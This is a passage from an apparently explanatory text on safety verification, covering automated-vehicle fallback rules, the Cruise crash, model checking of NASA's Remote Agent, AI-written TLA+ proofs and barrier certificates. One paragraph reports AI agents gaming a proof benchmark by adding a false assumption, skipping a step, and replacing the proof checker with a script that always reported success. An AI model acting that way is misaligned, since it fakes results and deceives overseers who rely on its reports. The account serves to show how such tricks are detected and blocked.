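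The manoeuvres were tested in simulations of a T-junction where a truck blocks the road. The stopping distance is v²/(2b), as in the obstacle example, and the braking rate b is at most μg, where μ is the road's friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The car can therefore avoid the truck by braking alone only if the time to collision is at least v/(2μg), or about 0.7 seconds at 50 km/h on a dry road. With less time, it has to steer round the truck. Across 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision, emergency braking avoided the crash in 45% of cases and steering manoeuvres in 81%. The mean impact speed fell from 18.9 km/h to about 9 km/h.

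These percentages are shares of a grid, not probabilities on the road, because the grid gives a warning time of a quarter of a second the same weight as one of nearly three seconds. The simulations also assume that the car perceives the truck correctly. A more robust finding is that the car could soften the collision but not avoid it in only 1.9% of cases. Engineers would therefore gain little at this junction by refining that intermediate outcome.

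The state machine has no state for a car that hasn't crashed but has lost a sensor, should not continue, and needs somewhere to stop.

### Safe states and minimal risk conditions

A *safe state* is one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. For a train with failed signalling, standing still is usually a safe state. An aircraft in flight has no such simple option. A car is in between, because whether it is safe when stationary depends on where it stopped.

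Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, use established terms for what happens after a fault. A *fail-safe* system gives up its function but remains in a safe state. A *fail-degraded* system also remains in a safe state but keeps working at reduced performance, which engineers call a *degraded mode*. For instance, a car with a weakened sensor might drive more slowly.

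*Fallback* is the general name for what an automated vehicle does when it can no longer drive normally. It may perform a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder, to reach a *minimal risk condition*, which is a stable, stopped state.

Designers have to choose between these responses early, because the choice affects the hardware. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, point out that the same fault requires different equipment depending on whether the vehicle must continue in a degraded mode or only complete a minimal risk manoeuvre. A vehicle that has to drive for another hour after losing a forward camera needs more backup sensing than one that only has to reach the roadside.

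The risk in a minimal risk condition is minimal only relative to the vehicle's other options at the time. If the steering fails on a motorway, stopping in the lane may be the least dangerous option and still be far too dangerous to be called safe. Brettin and colleagues distinguish "minimal risk" from "safe" because the risk in a minimal risk condition may exceed the level that society accepts. The manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to that condition can also be dangerous. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its radio connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions, this fallback was unsafe.

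In some states, a vehicle may have nowhere to retreat to. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its *operational design domain*, the conditions, such as road types and weather, that its makers designed it for. A remote operator takes over and starts guiding the car through, but the connection fails halfway. The operator can no longer control the car, and the automated system can't be relied on to stop the car safely because it wasn't designed for construction sites.

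Their solution is to let the car drive, under either kind of control, only where a dedicated onboard system can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. In a state model, this makes the availability of a retreat an invariant. Engineers then no longer have to prove that a mobile network will never fail, which they could not do.

### The rules as guards

European law already contains a small state model of this kind. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the conditions under which a fully automated vehicle can receive approval. Its provisions on fallback amount to these transitions:

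| Transition | Condition in the regulation |
|---|---|
| Normal driving → minimal risk manoeuvre | The vehicle reaches the boundary of its operational design domain, or a failure prevents it from driving itself |
| Manoeuvre → minimal risk condition | The vehicle has come to a full standstill in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road |
| Minimal risk condition → normal driving | Self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre has gone |
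| Minimal risk condition → slow move to a better place | An operator requests it, and the vehicle can do it safely at no more than 6 km/h |
| Stop after a crash → normal driving | Self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the vehicle is in a safe operational state |

The transition into the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) is compulsory, much like one that a mode invariant forces. The other transitions only become available when their conditions hold. Before the vehicle can leave the minimal risk condition, the law requires confirmation that "the cause(s) of the MRM is no longer present". The vehicle's self-checks can provide this confirmation without a human, so faulty diagnostics could stop a car unnecessarily or release it too early.

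The regulation uses the word "safe" less carefully than Brettin and colleagues do. It defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash", which a car stopped in a motorway lane might satisfy. But its definition of the manoeuvre equates this condition with "a safe condition".

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended these rules in March 2026, did not change the general guard on leaving the minimal risk condition. It added an annex on automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. The car must go directly into the minimal risk condition if it detects damage to itself or misuse, and it may leave the condition if a driver switches it to manual mode and drives it away. If a positioning error makes the car appear to have left its operational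 design domain, it may continue its trip once it has confirmed that it is still inside.

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted worldwide rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require manufacturers to present a safety case, and they require fallback to a "mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is more modest than "minimal", since one can mitigate a risk without reducing it to the minimum. As late as May 2026, one of the annexes still needed an amendment to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the proposal, *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026).

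The rules are due to become UN Regulation No. 185, but their legal adoption is not complete. The United Nations (2026) received the draft, still provisionally numbered, on 28 July and notified the countries in the underlying treaty. These countries have six months from the notice to object, so the objection period cannot end before late January 2027.

The safety of the stopping place remains a weak point. *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (April 2026), from the engineering society SAE, comments on the draft's reporting duties. Manufacturers would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place, a term the draft didn't define. A stop just beyond a blind bend would thus count as a successful fallback.

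### Getting going again

Most research on fallback covers only the period until the vehicle stops. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examined what should happen next for privately owned cars, and found no detailed procedure in European, German, Swiss or American rules or in the mandatory standards. The EU leaves the instructions to the manufacturer's operating manual. In Germany a remote operator can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes, whereas in Switzerland, if the car can't move off by itself, only a driver on site may move it. ISO 23793-1 requires human interaction before any vehicle resumes its trip, which is stricter than the EU guard.

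Kröger and Brettin list 27 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, including a failed power supply, a lost radio connection, flash ice, poor lane markings, passengers who interfere with the controls, and events the designers never considered. What the car can still do depends on the reason and the place. They distinguish stops in a lane from stops on the shoulder, and motorways from slower roads, which gives four situations. Combining these with the 27 reasons gives 108 cases, so a model with a single state called "minimal risk condition" leaves out much of what an operator needs to know.

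In each case the operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic or let it limp to a better place. Suppose heavy rain forces a car onto the hard shoulder of a motorway, and then the rain stops. The EU guard is satisfied because the cause has gone, but pulling out from a standstill into fast traffic may be more dangerous than waiting. A failed power supply will not recover by itself, and the car may have to use its remaining power to limp out of a live lane. During that move the connection could drop or the car could swerve into a faster lane. A guard on the return therefore has to check the original cause and also compare the risk of moving with the risk of staying.

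To work out the sequences, the authors drew "scenario trees" for five of the 27 reasons for the manoeuvre. Each tree starts with a reason and follows a chain of yes-or-no questions. Many branches ended with the car temporarily back in traffic, sometimes with a partly defective driving system. In some branches, the car never started the manoeuvre and kept driving in breach of its design limits or traffic rules. These results come from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, and the authors assign no probabilities, so the trees don't show how often each outcome would occur. The authors also found that an operator may have to choose between two unacceptable risks. They suggest that a car perhaps shouldn't drive on roads where its fallback would lead to such a choice, even if it can handle the driving.

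### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. It moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data for the firm's report, which appeared in January 2024.

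The car moved again because its software had classified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to respond to a side impact by pulling over out of traffic instead of staying where it was. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them, but it didn't classify or track her. A wrong classification also affected how an Uber test vehicle behaved in its fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

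Pulling over is normally a sensible minimal risk manoeuvre, since a car that stays stopped in a lane after every scrape may cause a second collision. But Cruise's software lacked an adequate guard on the transition from "stopped after a collision" to "pulling over". Such a guard would let the car move only if the software had accounted for everyone the car might have hit and confirmed that nobody was underneath or against it. If either was uncertain, the guard would have to keep the car stopped. Cruise's software treated its estimate of the collision as the true state, so it didn't keep the car stopped.

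The EU guard on driving after a crash, which did not apply in California, might not have prevented this. It blocks a return to *normal operation*, but under the same provision the vehicle is to aim for a stop and a minimal risk manoeuvre, and pulling over to the kerb fits that description. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay stopped after a collision of this kind.

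## How can every reachable state be searched?

Cruise's missing guard came to light only after the crash. If a model has finitely many states, software can look for such gaps beforehand by working through every state the system can reach. The simplest method is *breadth-first search*:

1. Put the starting states in a queue and mark them as seen.
2. Take the first state from the queue. If it is hazardous, stop and report the trace that led to it.
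3. Otherwise, find every transition whose guard holds in that state. If a transition leads to an unseen state, mark that state as seen, record where it came from, and add it to the end of the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If the queue runs empty, no hazardous state is reachable.

No state enters the queue twice, so the search always ends. It also finds the shortest trace to a hazard, because it examines all the states n steps from the start before any that are n + 1 steps away. On the shuttle it finds these states:

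| Steps | State | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stopped, door closed, no start pending | (start) |
| 1 | Stopped, door closed, start pending | Request start |
| 1 | Stopped, door open, no start pending | Open door |
| 2 | Moving, door closed, no start pending | Request start, depart |
| 2 | Stopped, door open, start pending | Request start, open door |
| 3 | Moving, door open, no start pending | Request start, open door, depart |

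The last state is hazardous. Someone requests a start while the door is closed, someone else opens the door, and the shuttle then carries out the stored command. The guard tests the door when the request arrives, but the shuttle relies on the result later, when it departs.

Adding "door closed" to the guard on departure removes the last row. The search then reaches five of the eight states, none of them hazardous, so "the shuttle is never moving with the door open" is an invariant. The designer could instead prevent the door from opening while a start is pending, which leaves four reachable states. Both designs are safe, but only the first lets a late passenger board.

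### Requirements about order

The requirement □(*pending* ⇒ ◇*moving*) means that a pending start always eventually leads to movement. No single state can violate it, so a program has to examine infinite runs to check it. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues outline how the model checker SPIN does this in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

SPIN first negates the formula, which gives ◇(*pending* ∧ □¬*moving*). This means that at some moment a start is pending, and from then on the shuttle never moves. SPIN then turns the negation into a *Büchi automaton*, a state machine that reads an infinite run and accepts it if the machine can be in a marked state infinitely often. This automaton needs only two states, Watch and Stuck. It begins in Watch and may stay there whatever happens. When a start is pending and the shuttle is stopped, the automaton may move to Stuck, the marked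 state, where it can stay only while the shuttle doesn't move. It therefore accepts exactly the runs that break the requirement.

SPIN then runs the model and the automaton side by side. Each state of this *product* is a pair, one state of the shuttle and one of the automaton. For the shuttle with the new guard on departure, 7 of the 5 × 2 = 10 pairs are reachable. Because the product is finite, the requirement fails exactly when some reachable cycle passes through Stuck. Such a cycle exists here, and the counterexample is "request start" followed by "open door, close door" repeated forever, with the start still pending.

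Whether this is a fault depends on the passengers. Departure is possible each time the door closes, so the fairness assumption from the first section excludes this run, and the requirement holds. For a safety property about order, such as the cash machine's PIN rule, a finite trace is enough to show a violation, so the program only has to search the product for a bad state, not for cycles.

### State explosion

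Ten independent shuttles of the repaired design have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint states, which a computer can search. Twenty have about 9.5 × 10¹³, which would take three years to search at a million states per second. This growth is called *state explosion*, and each of the main remedies has a drawback.

*Partial-order reduction* skips orderings that make no difference. If ten stopped shuttles each open their door once, there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, which pass through 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and all end in the same one. A search that follows a single order visits 11 states. Two actions are independent if neither can enable or disable the other and both orders lead to the same state. *Partial-Order Reduction in Symbolic State-Space Exploration* explains that one representative order is enough to verify local properties. But if the requirement is that shuttle 3 opens its door before shuttle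 7, the search has to keep both orders. The method also can't check requirements about the next step, since it may remove or reorder the steps in between, and it saves little when the components interact constantly.

*Symbolic search* stores a formula that describes a set of states, instead of listing them. The five reachable states of the repaired shuttle are exactly those that satisfy

¬*moving* ∨ (¬*open* ∧ ¬*pending*)

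and ten copies of this formula, one for each shuttle, describe all 9,765,625 joint states. Let R be the formula for the states found so far and T the formula for the transition relation. Each round of the search adds every state that is one step away:

R_new(s′) = R(s′) ∨ ∃s (R(s) ∧ T(s, s′)).

The search ends when a round adds no new states to R, the set of states reached so far. Many tools store R as a *binary decision diagram*, a graph that branches on the variables in a fixed order and stores identical branches only once.

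Using decision diagrams makes performance less predictable, because a set of states may have no compact diagram. Vander Meulen and Pecheur (2011) report that decision diagrams work badly for loosely synchronised components, which partial-order reduction handles well, and they combine the two methods. Andrew Helwer, a software engineer who has written a guide to building model checkers, complains of "performance cliffs" in symbolic tools, where a small change to a formula turns a check that took less than a second into one that does not finish in the time allowed.

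*Bounded model checking* limits the length of the traces. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) puts its question as whether any execution of length at most K violates the requirement. With I for the starting states and B for the bad ones, the formula is

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(s_{K−1}, s_K) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(s_K)).

The engineer gives this formula to an *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether any values of the variables make a formula true. It can handle arithmetic as well as yes-or-no variables. If the solver returns SAT, it also provides such values, which describe a counterexample. UNSAT means that no such values exist. For the original shuttle, the solver returns UNSAT for K = 2 and SAT for K = 3.

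An UNSAT result doesn't cover anything that happens after step K. In a model with eight states, K = 7 covers every reachable state, because the shortest trace to a state never visits the same state twice. For a large model, the corresponding bound is usually too large to search. The number of possible event orderings also multiplies in bounded search, and Vander Meulen and Pecheur combined it with partial-order reduction in *Combining Partial Order Reduction with Bounded Model Checking* (2009).

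Engineers also make the model itself smaller. In *Model Checking: A Tutorial Overview*, Stephan Merz does this for the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which two parties use to confirm each other's identity over an insecure network. His model has two honest participants, each limited to one session, and one intruder, who can store only one message. This small model is enough for SPIN to find, in a fraction of a second, an attack in which the intruder impersonates one participant to the other. Researchers had discovered this flaw, also by model checking, some 17 years after the protocol was published.

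SPIN finds no violation in the repaired protocol. But the model leaves out attacks that need two sessions at once, so Merz regards model checking as a way of debugging rather than verification. An error found in a small model is often real, and replaying the trace on the actual system can confirm it. A result with no errors is harder to interpret, because simplifying the system may have removed errors from the model.

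### The Remote Agent

NASA's Remote Agent was an artificial intelligence program that controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for a few days in May 1999. Operators gave it goals instead of detailed commands. A planner turned the goals into a plan, a component called the Executive carried it out, and a third component diagnosed faults. The Executive ran many tasks at once, so its behaviour depended on the order in which the computer switched between them.

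In April and May 1997, while the software was still in development, Havelund and colleagues used SPIN to check some of the Executive's core services. A task that photographs an asteroid needs the camera to be on, so it locks that property in a table to keep other tasks from changing it. A background program, the daemon, compares the table with a record of the spacecraft's actual condition. If a locked property no longer holds, the daemon interrupts the tasks that depend on it. When it has nothing to do, it sleeps until an event wakes it.

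The team used judgement to reduce about 3,000 lines of LISP to a 500-line model with a small number of tasks and properties, and did not prove that the simplifications preserved errors. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks. SPIN then explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, in at most 20 seconds per run. One requirement was that a task releases all its locks before it ends. The other, which has the same form as the shuttle's, was that whenever a property is broken, the tasks that depend on it are eventually informed and terminated.

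The checks revealed five errors, all of which were in the LISP code as well as the model. One broke the first requirement, three broke the second, and the fifth only made the program repeat some work. The developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found them. In the first error, the daemon could interrupt a task while it was releasing a lock, and the task then ended with the lock still held. The programmers had protected all the code except the release itself against such interruptions.

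One of the other errors was a race between a test and a wait:

1. The daemon finds all the locks in order. It compares a counter of events with the value it stored earlier, finds them equal, and decides to sleep.
2. Before it falls asleep, a property breaks. The resulting signal increases the counter but wakes nothing, because the daemon is still awake.
3. The daemon goes to sleep on the strength of the earlier test. The signal has passed, and the broken property goes undetected.

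As with the shuttle's door, the program tests a condition and relies on it later. The team proposed putting the test and the wait in a *critical section*, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on the morning of 17 May 1999. At about seven the next morning, the ground team noticed that it hadn't switched off the ion engine as planned. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, the Remote Agent team's account by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, reports that the spacecraft was healthy but the Executive was stuck. Two of its threads, which are sequences of instructions that run concurrently, were each waiting for a signal from the other. One thread had tested its event counter, but the other's signal arrived before the first fell asleep, and then neither could wake the other. The 1997 error had recurred in a sibling subsystem, where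 a critical section was again missing.

More than 300 hours of system-level testing had missed it. Nayak and colleagues write that the wrong thread had not won "even once in thousands of previous races" on the ground. A tester has little control over when the computer switches between threads, whereas a model checker tries every switch the model allows, however unlikely. Testing was still valuable, and by their count it exposed over 800 other bugs in six months. (Havelund and colleagues give a lower figure, 100 to 200 in 18 months.)

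The team found the cause the same afternoon and wrote a patch. Mission managers decided not to send it because the team had not tested it enough and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur. That Friday, the Remote Agent ran a new six-hour scenario with the faulty code still on board and completed the remaining 30% of its objectives.

Meanwhile, Havelund's group tried to find the error over a weekend without help from the Remote Agent team. One subgroup read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The other, which wasn't told where the suspected error lay, modelled them in Java. A translator called Java PathFinder converted the model into SPIN's language, and by Sunday SPIN had found the deadlock. Members of both subgroups recognised the pattern from 1997, so this was not a blind test of the method. It does show how quickly a checker can confirm a suspicion, since the abstraction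 took only about two hours once the group had narrowed down the code.

The 1997 check could not have caught the flight error, because the programmers wrote the faulty code afterwards. The case is therefore strong evidence that exhaustive search finds errors that testing misses, but it also shows that the result applies only to the code that somebody has modelled.

The event counters also need careful abstraction because they can grow without limit, which makes the number of states infinite. In the weekend model, the group made the counter return to 0 after 2, so three events in quick succession would bring it back to the same value, which can't happen in the real program. The group later built a tool that replaces the numbers with yes-or-no facts, such as "the stored count equals the event count". When an update leaves such a fact uncertain, the abstract program allows both answers. As with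 the simplified braking model, a safety proof therefore also holds for the real program, but some counterexamples may be traces that the real program cannot produce.

### A drone in every permitted environment

A search like SPIN's covers every behaviour in the surroundings that the engineer has modelled, but for a drone, the surroundings are often the uncertain part. Five obstacles, each filling one cell of a 20 × 20 × 10 grid, can be placed in about 8.5 × 10¹⁵ ways, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them.

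In a 2026 study, Ain, Kole and colleagues, in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, let an SMT solver choose the environment. The drone follows a fixed mission policy. Its state model has a starting state, navigation states, a landing state and an emergency state, which the drone enters when it can no longer recover safely. The model includes the drone's position in three dimensions, its battery charge and its altitude limits. Obstacles and no-fly zones are variables that can take any value within set bounds. If e is an environment, the solver has to determine whether

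The search checks whether there is a permitted environment e in which the drone could follow a run of states s₀, …, s_K that breaks a mission requirement.

A SAT result gives engineers a specific arrangement of obstacles and the flight that fails in it, which they could load directly into a simulator. An UNSAT result means that the mission succeeds in every permitted environment, including those no tester would have thought of.

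That guarantee is much broader than one for a single map, but it doesn't cover more obstacles or a longer flight than the bounds allow. The model also moves the drone in discrete steps, so the engineer has to make sure that a thin obstacle can't fit unnoticed between two consecutive positions.

A second drone study from the same year shows why it is important to check enough requirements. *BehaVerify* (2026) describes a model checker for behaviour trees, a common way of programming robots that a later section explains. Its designers recreated a drone from an earlier study as closely as their tool allowed. About four million (2²²) of the drone's 2⁵¹ conceivable states were reachable. The checker found that a low-battery event could mask a later critical-battery event, so that the drone failed to land. The earlier study missed this fault because its specification contained no requirement about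 the battery. *BehaVerify* reports that the team found it because quick checks encouraged them to try more requirements. When the team rewrote the drone's program so that less of its memory was hidden inside the tree, the number of reachable states also fell to about 65,000 (2¹⁶).

### What AI-written proofs change

A search establishes an invariant by visiting all the reachable states. A proof can do it without visiting any, and it also works when there are infinitely many. The prover needs an *inductive invariant*, a condition Inv that meets three tests:

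- Inv is true in every starting state.
- If Inv is true in a state, it is true after every transition from that state.
- Inv implies the safety requirement.

For the shuttle with the extra guard on departure, "not moving with the door open" passes all three tests on its own. In the other design, where the door can't open while a start is pending, the same condition fails the second test. It allows the state "stopped, door open, start pending", from which the shuttle can depart with its door open. That state is unreachable, but the test covers every state in which the condition holds. The prover therefore has to add "no start is pending while the door is open", and the combined condition passes. Finding such additions for a real system used to take experts a lot of work.

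In *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (August 2026), Helwer describes the old trade-off for users of TLA+, a language for writing state models that is popular among designers of distributed computer systems. As a rule of thumb, a state-by-state search gave them perhaps 80% of the confidence of a proof for roughly 20% of the effort. He argues that AI provers may have ended this trade-off, since an engineer can now pay for a decent chance of an automatically written proof. He expects state-by-state search to lose much of its appeal, although any software engineer can understand it.

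Results from the following months support him on cost. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) translated TLA+ models into the language of another proof tool, and AI agents proved 3,094 of 5,160 properties. For a subset of 492 properties that the agents proved in two translations, the median cost per proof was $1.67 in one and $2.07 in the other.

The agents still fail on most of the harder problems. *TLAPS-Bench*, by Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), contains 265 properties of 95 models, drawn mainly from computer hardware, databases and distributed systems. The team has retired most of those that AI agents can already prove, leaving 70. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of these within three attempts, at about $11 per proved property, including the cost of the failures. It proved all 15 properties of a protocol that keeps the memory caches of several processors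 consistent, but none of the 18 for ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers. GPT-6 Astra proved two of those 18 after finding a simpler invariant.

Proofs also cover configurations that a search leaves out. The developers of the MongoDB database had model-checked their TLA+ model with only one router, the component that directs requests to servers, so even a complete search could not expose errors that require two. While Cheng and colleagues were preparing the benchmark, an AI agent found that the model wrongly allowed one transaction to use two routers, which read the data as it stood at different times.

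But a false property can't be proved, and designs usually contain errors at first. Strelbytska and colleagues report that their system cannot reliably distinguish a false property from one that is hard to prove. Their proof checker identifies the step that failed but doesn't produce a counterexample. An engineer checking the original shuttle with only a prover might spend a long time on failed attempts, whereas a search would have returned the three steps to the hazard at once.

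AI provers also depend on search for this reason. Cheng and colleagues' agents repeatedly run model checkers on candidate invariants and use the counterexamples to correct the invariants. The team also used model checking to find the deliberate error in a well-known challenge problem about another cache protocol. After the team repaired the protocol model, none of the AI models could prove it correct.

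AI also reduces the work of setting up a search. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026) describes a tool that wrote a model and a safety property for etcd, a widely used data store. A model checker found a violation of the property after 55 states and returned a six-step counterexample. The AI turn that produced this result cost about 30 cents. This is one favourable case reported by the tool's developer, but it weakens the economic argument against search, because modelling has always been a large part of the expense. At NASA, the modelling took 12 weeks of work and each search took seconds.

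Engineers who rely on AI-written proofs have to guard against a new kind of failure, in which the AI makes an unproven claim appear proven. In the runs that Cheng and colleagues recorded, one agent added a false assumption from which anything follows, another left out the proof of a step it relied on, and a third replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. The team's software blocks these tricks by keeping the model read-only, tracing every step to a proof, and repeating the final check in a clean environment.

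Helwer thinks the future of state-by-state search lies mainly in testing. Engineers can use a model to generate test cases that drive a real program through its states, and to check whether the behaviour recorded in a log is permitted. He warns that both uses are laborious to set up, because almost no existing software was designed for them. Both test the program itself, so a proof about the model can't replace them.

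## How is safety proved when the state changes continuously?

A state-by-state search can't cover the braking vehicle because its gap and speed are real numbers. The regions that Alur and Dill used for timed automata don't work for hybrid automata in general. In *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) proved that no algorithm can decide reachability even for all timed automata with one added stopwatch. A stopwatch is a clock that can pause and resume, such as a meter that counts a motor's running hours.

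The stopwatch also shows how narrow the decidable cases are. Software can decide reachability for rectangular automata only if every switch that changes a variable's range of rates also resets that variable. A stopwatch breaks this condition because it keeps its reading when its rate drops from 1 to 0.

Mitra's lecture slides, *Reachability analysis*, outline the proof that no algorithm can decide reachability for rectangular automata. The proof uses a simple computer with a short program and two counters, which can carry out any computation. A hybrid automaton can simulate this machine and enter a certain mode if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that decided reachability would therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

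No method can prove safety for every model, but a proof for a particular vehicle may still be possible. Engineers usually do this by finding an invariant or computing a set that encloses every trajectory. An invariant can cover all speeds and unlimited time, but someone has to find it. Software can compute an enclosure automatically, though usually only for a limited time and a small range of starting states.

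### The braking proof

The braking model has a gap d, a speed v, a braking rate b and a time T between the controller's decisions. The proof uses the quantity

q = d − v²/(2b),

which is the gap that would remain if the vehicle braked from now until it stopped. During braking, d changes at the rate −v and v at the rate −b, so

q̇ = −v − 2v(−b)/(2b) = −v + v = 0.

While the vehicle brakes, the gap and the stopping distance shrink equally fast, so their difference q stays the same. While the vehicle drives on at speed v, q falls at the rate v, so it falls by at most vT before the next decision, where T is the longest time between decisions.

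Suppose the controller may drive on for another cycle only if d ≥ vT + v²/(2b), which is the same as q ≥ vT, and must otherwise brake. Then q ≥ 0 is an inductive invariant, because it passes the three tests from the previous section:

- It is true at the start, provided that the vehicle begins with enough room to stop.
- It stays true. Braking doesn't change q, and a cycle of driving reduces it by at most vT, which the guard has already allowed for.
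- It implies safety. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, d can't be negative when q ≥ 0.

With v = 15 m/s, b = 5 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, the vehicle travels 7.5 metres before its next decision and then needs 22.5 metres to stop, so it may drive on only if the gap is at least 30 metres. At 10 m/s the required gap was 15 metres, so increasing the speed by half doubles it. A vehicle that drives on at exactly 30 metres stops just as it touches the obstacle, so a designer would add some clearance. A simulation tests one combination of numbers at a time, whereas this proof covers every speed, braking rate and cycle time, and any number of cycles.

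The proof still holds if the brakes are stronger than b, because q then rises during braking, but it fails if they are weaker, because q then falls. A later section deals with errors in the braking strength and the measured gap.

If the vehicle may also accelerate at a rate of up to A between decisions, it travels further and has to brake from a higher speed. The guard then has to be

d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b).

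For A = 2 m/s² this gives about 33.4 metres. Under the old guard, a vehicle could start accelerating at a gap of 30 metres, brake half a second later and still hit the obstacle at about 5.8 m/s.

### Barrier certificates

The stopping-distance formula made the braking invariant easy to guess. For less familiar motion, engineers need a systematic way to look for one. Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed such a method in 2004. A *barrier certificate* is a function B that assigns a number to every state. Let the state x change according to ẋ = f(x, w), where w is a disturbance, such as wind, that can take any value in a given range. B must then meet three conditions:

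- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- ∇B(x) · f(x, w) ≤ 0 for every state and disturbance, which means that B never increases along a trajectory.

Every trajectory starts with the barrier function B at or below zero, and B can't rise along it, so the trajectory never reaches an unsafe state, where B is positive. This proves safety without solving the differential equations.

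In a hybrid automaton, each mode has its own function. A switch must not lead from a state where the old mode's function is at most zero to one where the new mode's function is positive. With t as the time since the last decision, these functions work for the braking vehicle:

B_Brake = v²/(2b) − d

B_Drive = v²/(2b) + v(T − t) − d

Both stay constant within their modes. The extra term in B_Drive is the distance that the vehicle will still cover before it can react.

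Requiring that B never increases anywhere is stricter than necessary, since only a crossing from B = 0 to positive values is dangerous. Prajna and Jadbabaie also state a theorem with a weaker condition, which requires ∇B · f ≤ 0 only where B = 0, but as printed it is false. Take a single variable x that starts at −1, grows at the rate 1 and is unsafe from 1 upwards. The function B = x³ meets all the theorem's conditions, because its slope at x = 0 is zero, yet x still reaches 1. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) avoids this error by requiring B to decrease strictly wherever it is zero. The braking functions don't meet that condition, because they are constant, but they do meet the original requirement that B never increases.

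To find a certificate, software starts with a polynomial whose coefficients are unknown. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can't be negative, so the software turns each condition into a requirement that some polynomial be a sum of squares. It then finds the coefficients by semidefinite programming, a standard optimisation method. For polynomials of a fixed degree, the computation time grows only polynomially with the number of state variables.

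The method requires the equations of motion to be polynomial or to be enclosed by a polynomial model. If the search for a certificate fails, the system may be unsafe, or the certificate may just need a higher degree. For random disturbances, a related method in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

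### Proofs that software can check

The false theorem shows that experts can make mistakes in short proofs. Platzer (2024), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems Logic and Its Refinements*, describes *differential dynamic logic*, which lets software check every step. The engineer writes the model as a short program α and the claim as

ψ → [α]φ.

This means that if ψ is true at the start, φ is true after every possible run of α. The claim about the braking vehicle becomes

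b > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ d ≥ v²/(2b) →
[( ((?d ≥ vT + v²/(2b); a := 0) ∪ a := −b); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T} )∗] d ≥ 0

The question mark introduces a test that a run must pass, and ∪ is a free choice between two options. The braces contain the equations of motion, which the system may follow for any length of time while the conditions after the & hold. The star repeats the whole cycle any number of times.

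The prover uses axioms to break the program into smaller parts. For a choice, the axiom is

[α ∪ β]P ↔ [α]P ∧ [β]P,

so the vehicle is safe only if both driving on and braking are safe. Another axiom, [α; β]P ↔ [α][β]P, separates consecutive steps. For the repetition, the prover needs an invariant, here d ≥ v²/(2b).

The prover must still handle the equations of motion. In Platzer's example, a car at position x must not pass a point m. If it brakes from speed v with deceleration b, its position after time t is x + vt − bt²/2, so the prover has to show that this is at most m for every t ≥ 0. The expression is largest at t = v/b, where it equals x + v²/(2b). This is at most m if v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which is the stopping-distance condition again. Only arithmetic is left, and an algorithm can decide it.

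Most differential equations have no solution that can be written as a formula, but the prover can reason about rates of change instead. For example, if e is zero now and its rate of change is zero throughout the motion, then e stays zero. The proof above used this rule to show that q is constant during braking. Platzer reports that for polynomial differential equations, the logic can prove every true invariant written in ordinary arithmetic and disprove every false one. The hard part is therefore finding the right invariant.

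The theorem prover KeYmaera X implements this logic. Researchers have used it for obstacle avoidance by ground robots, for train control and for aircraft. According to Platzer, the work exposed several mistakes in published methods for proving that a system eventually reaches its goal.

### An aircraft that should have kept climbing

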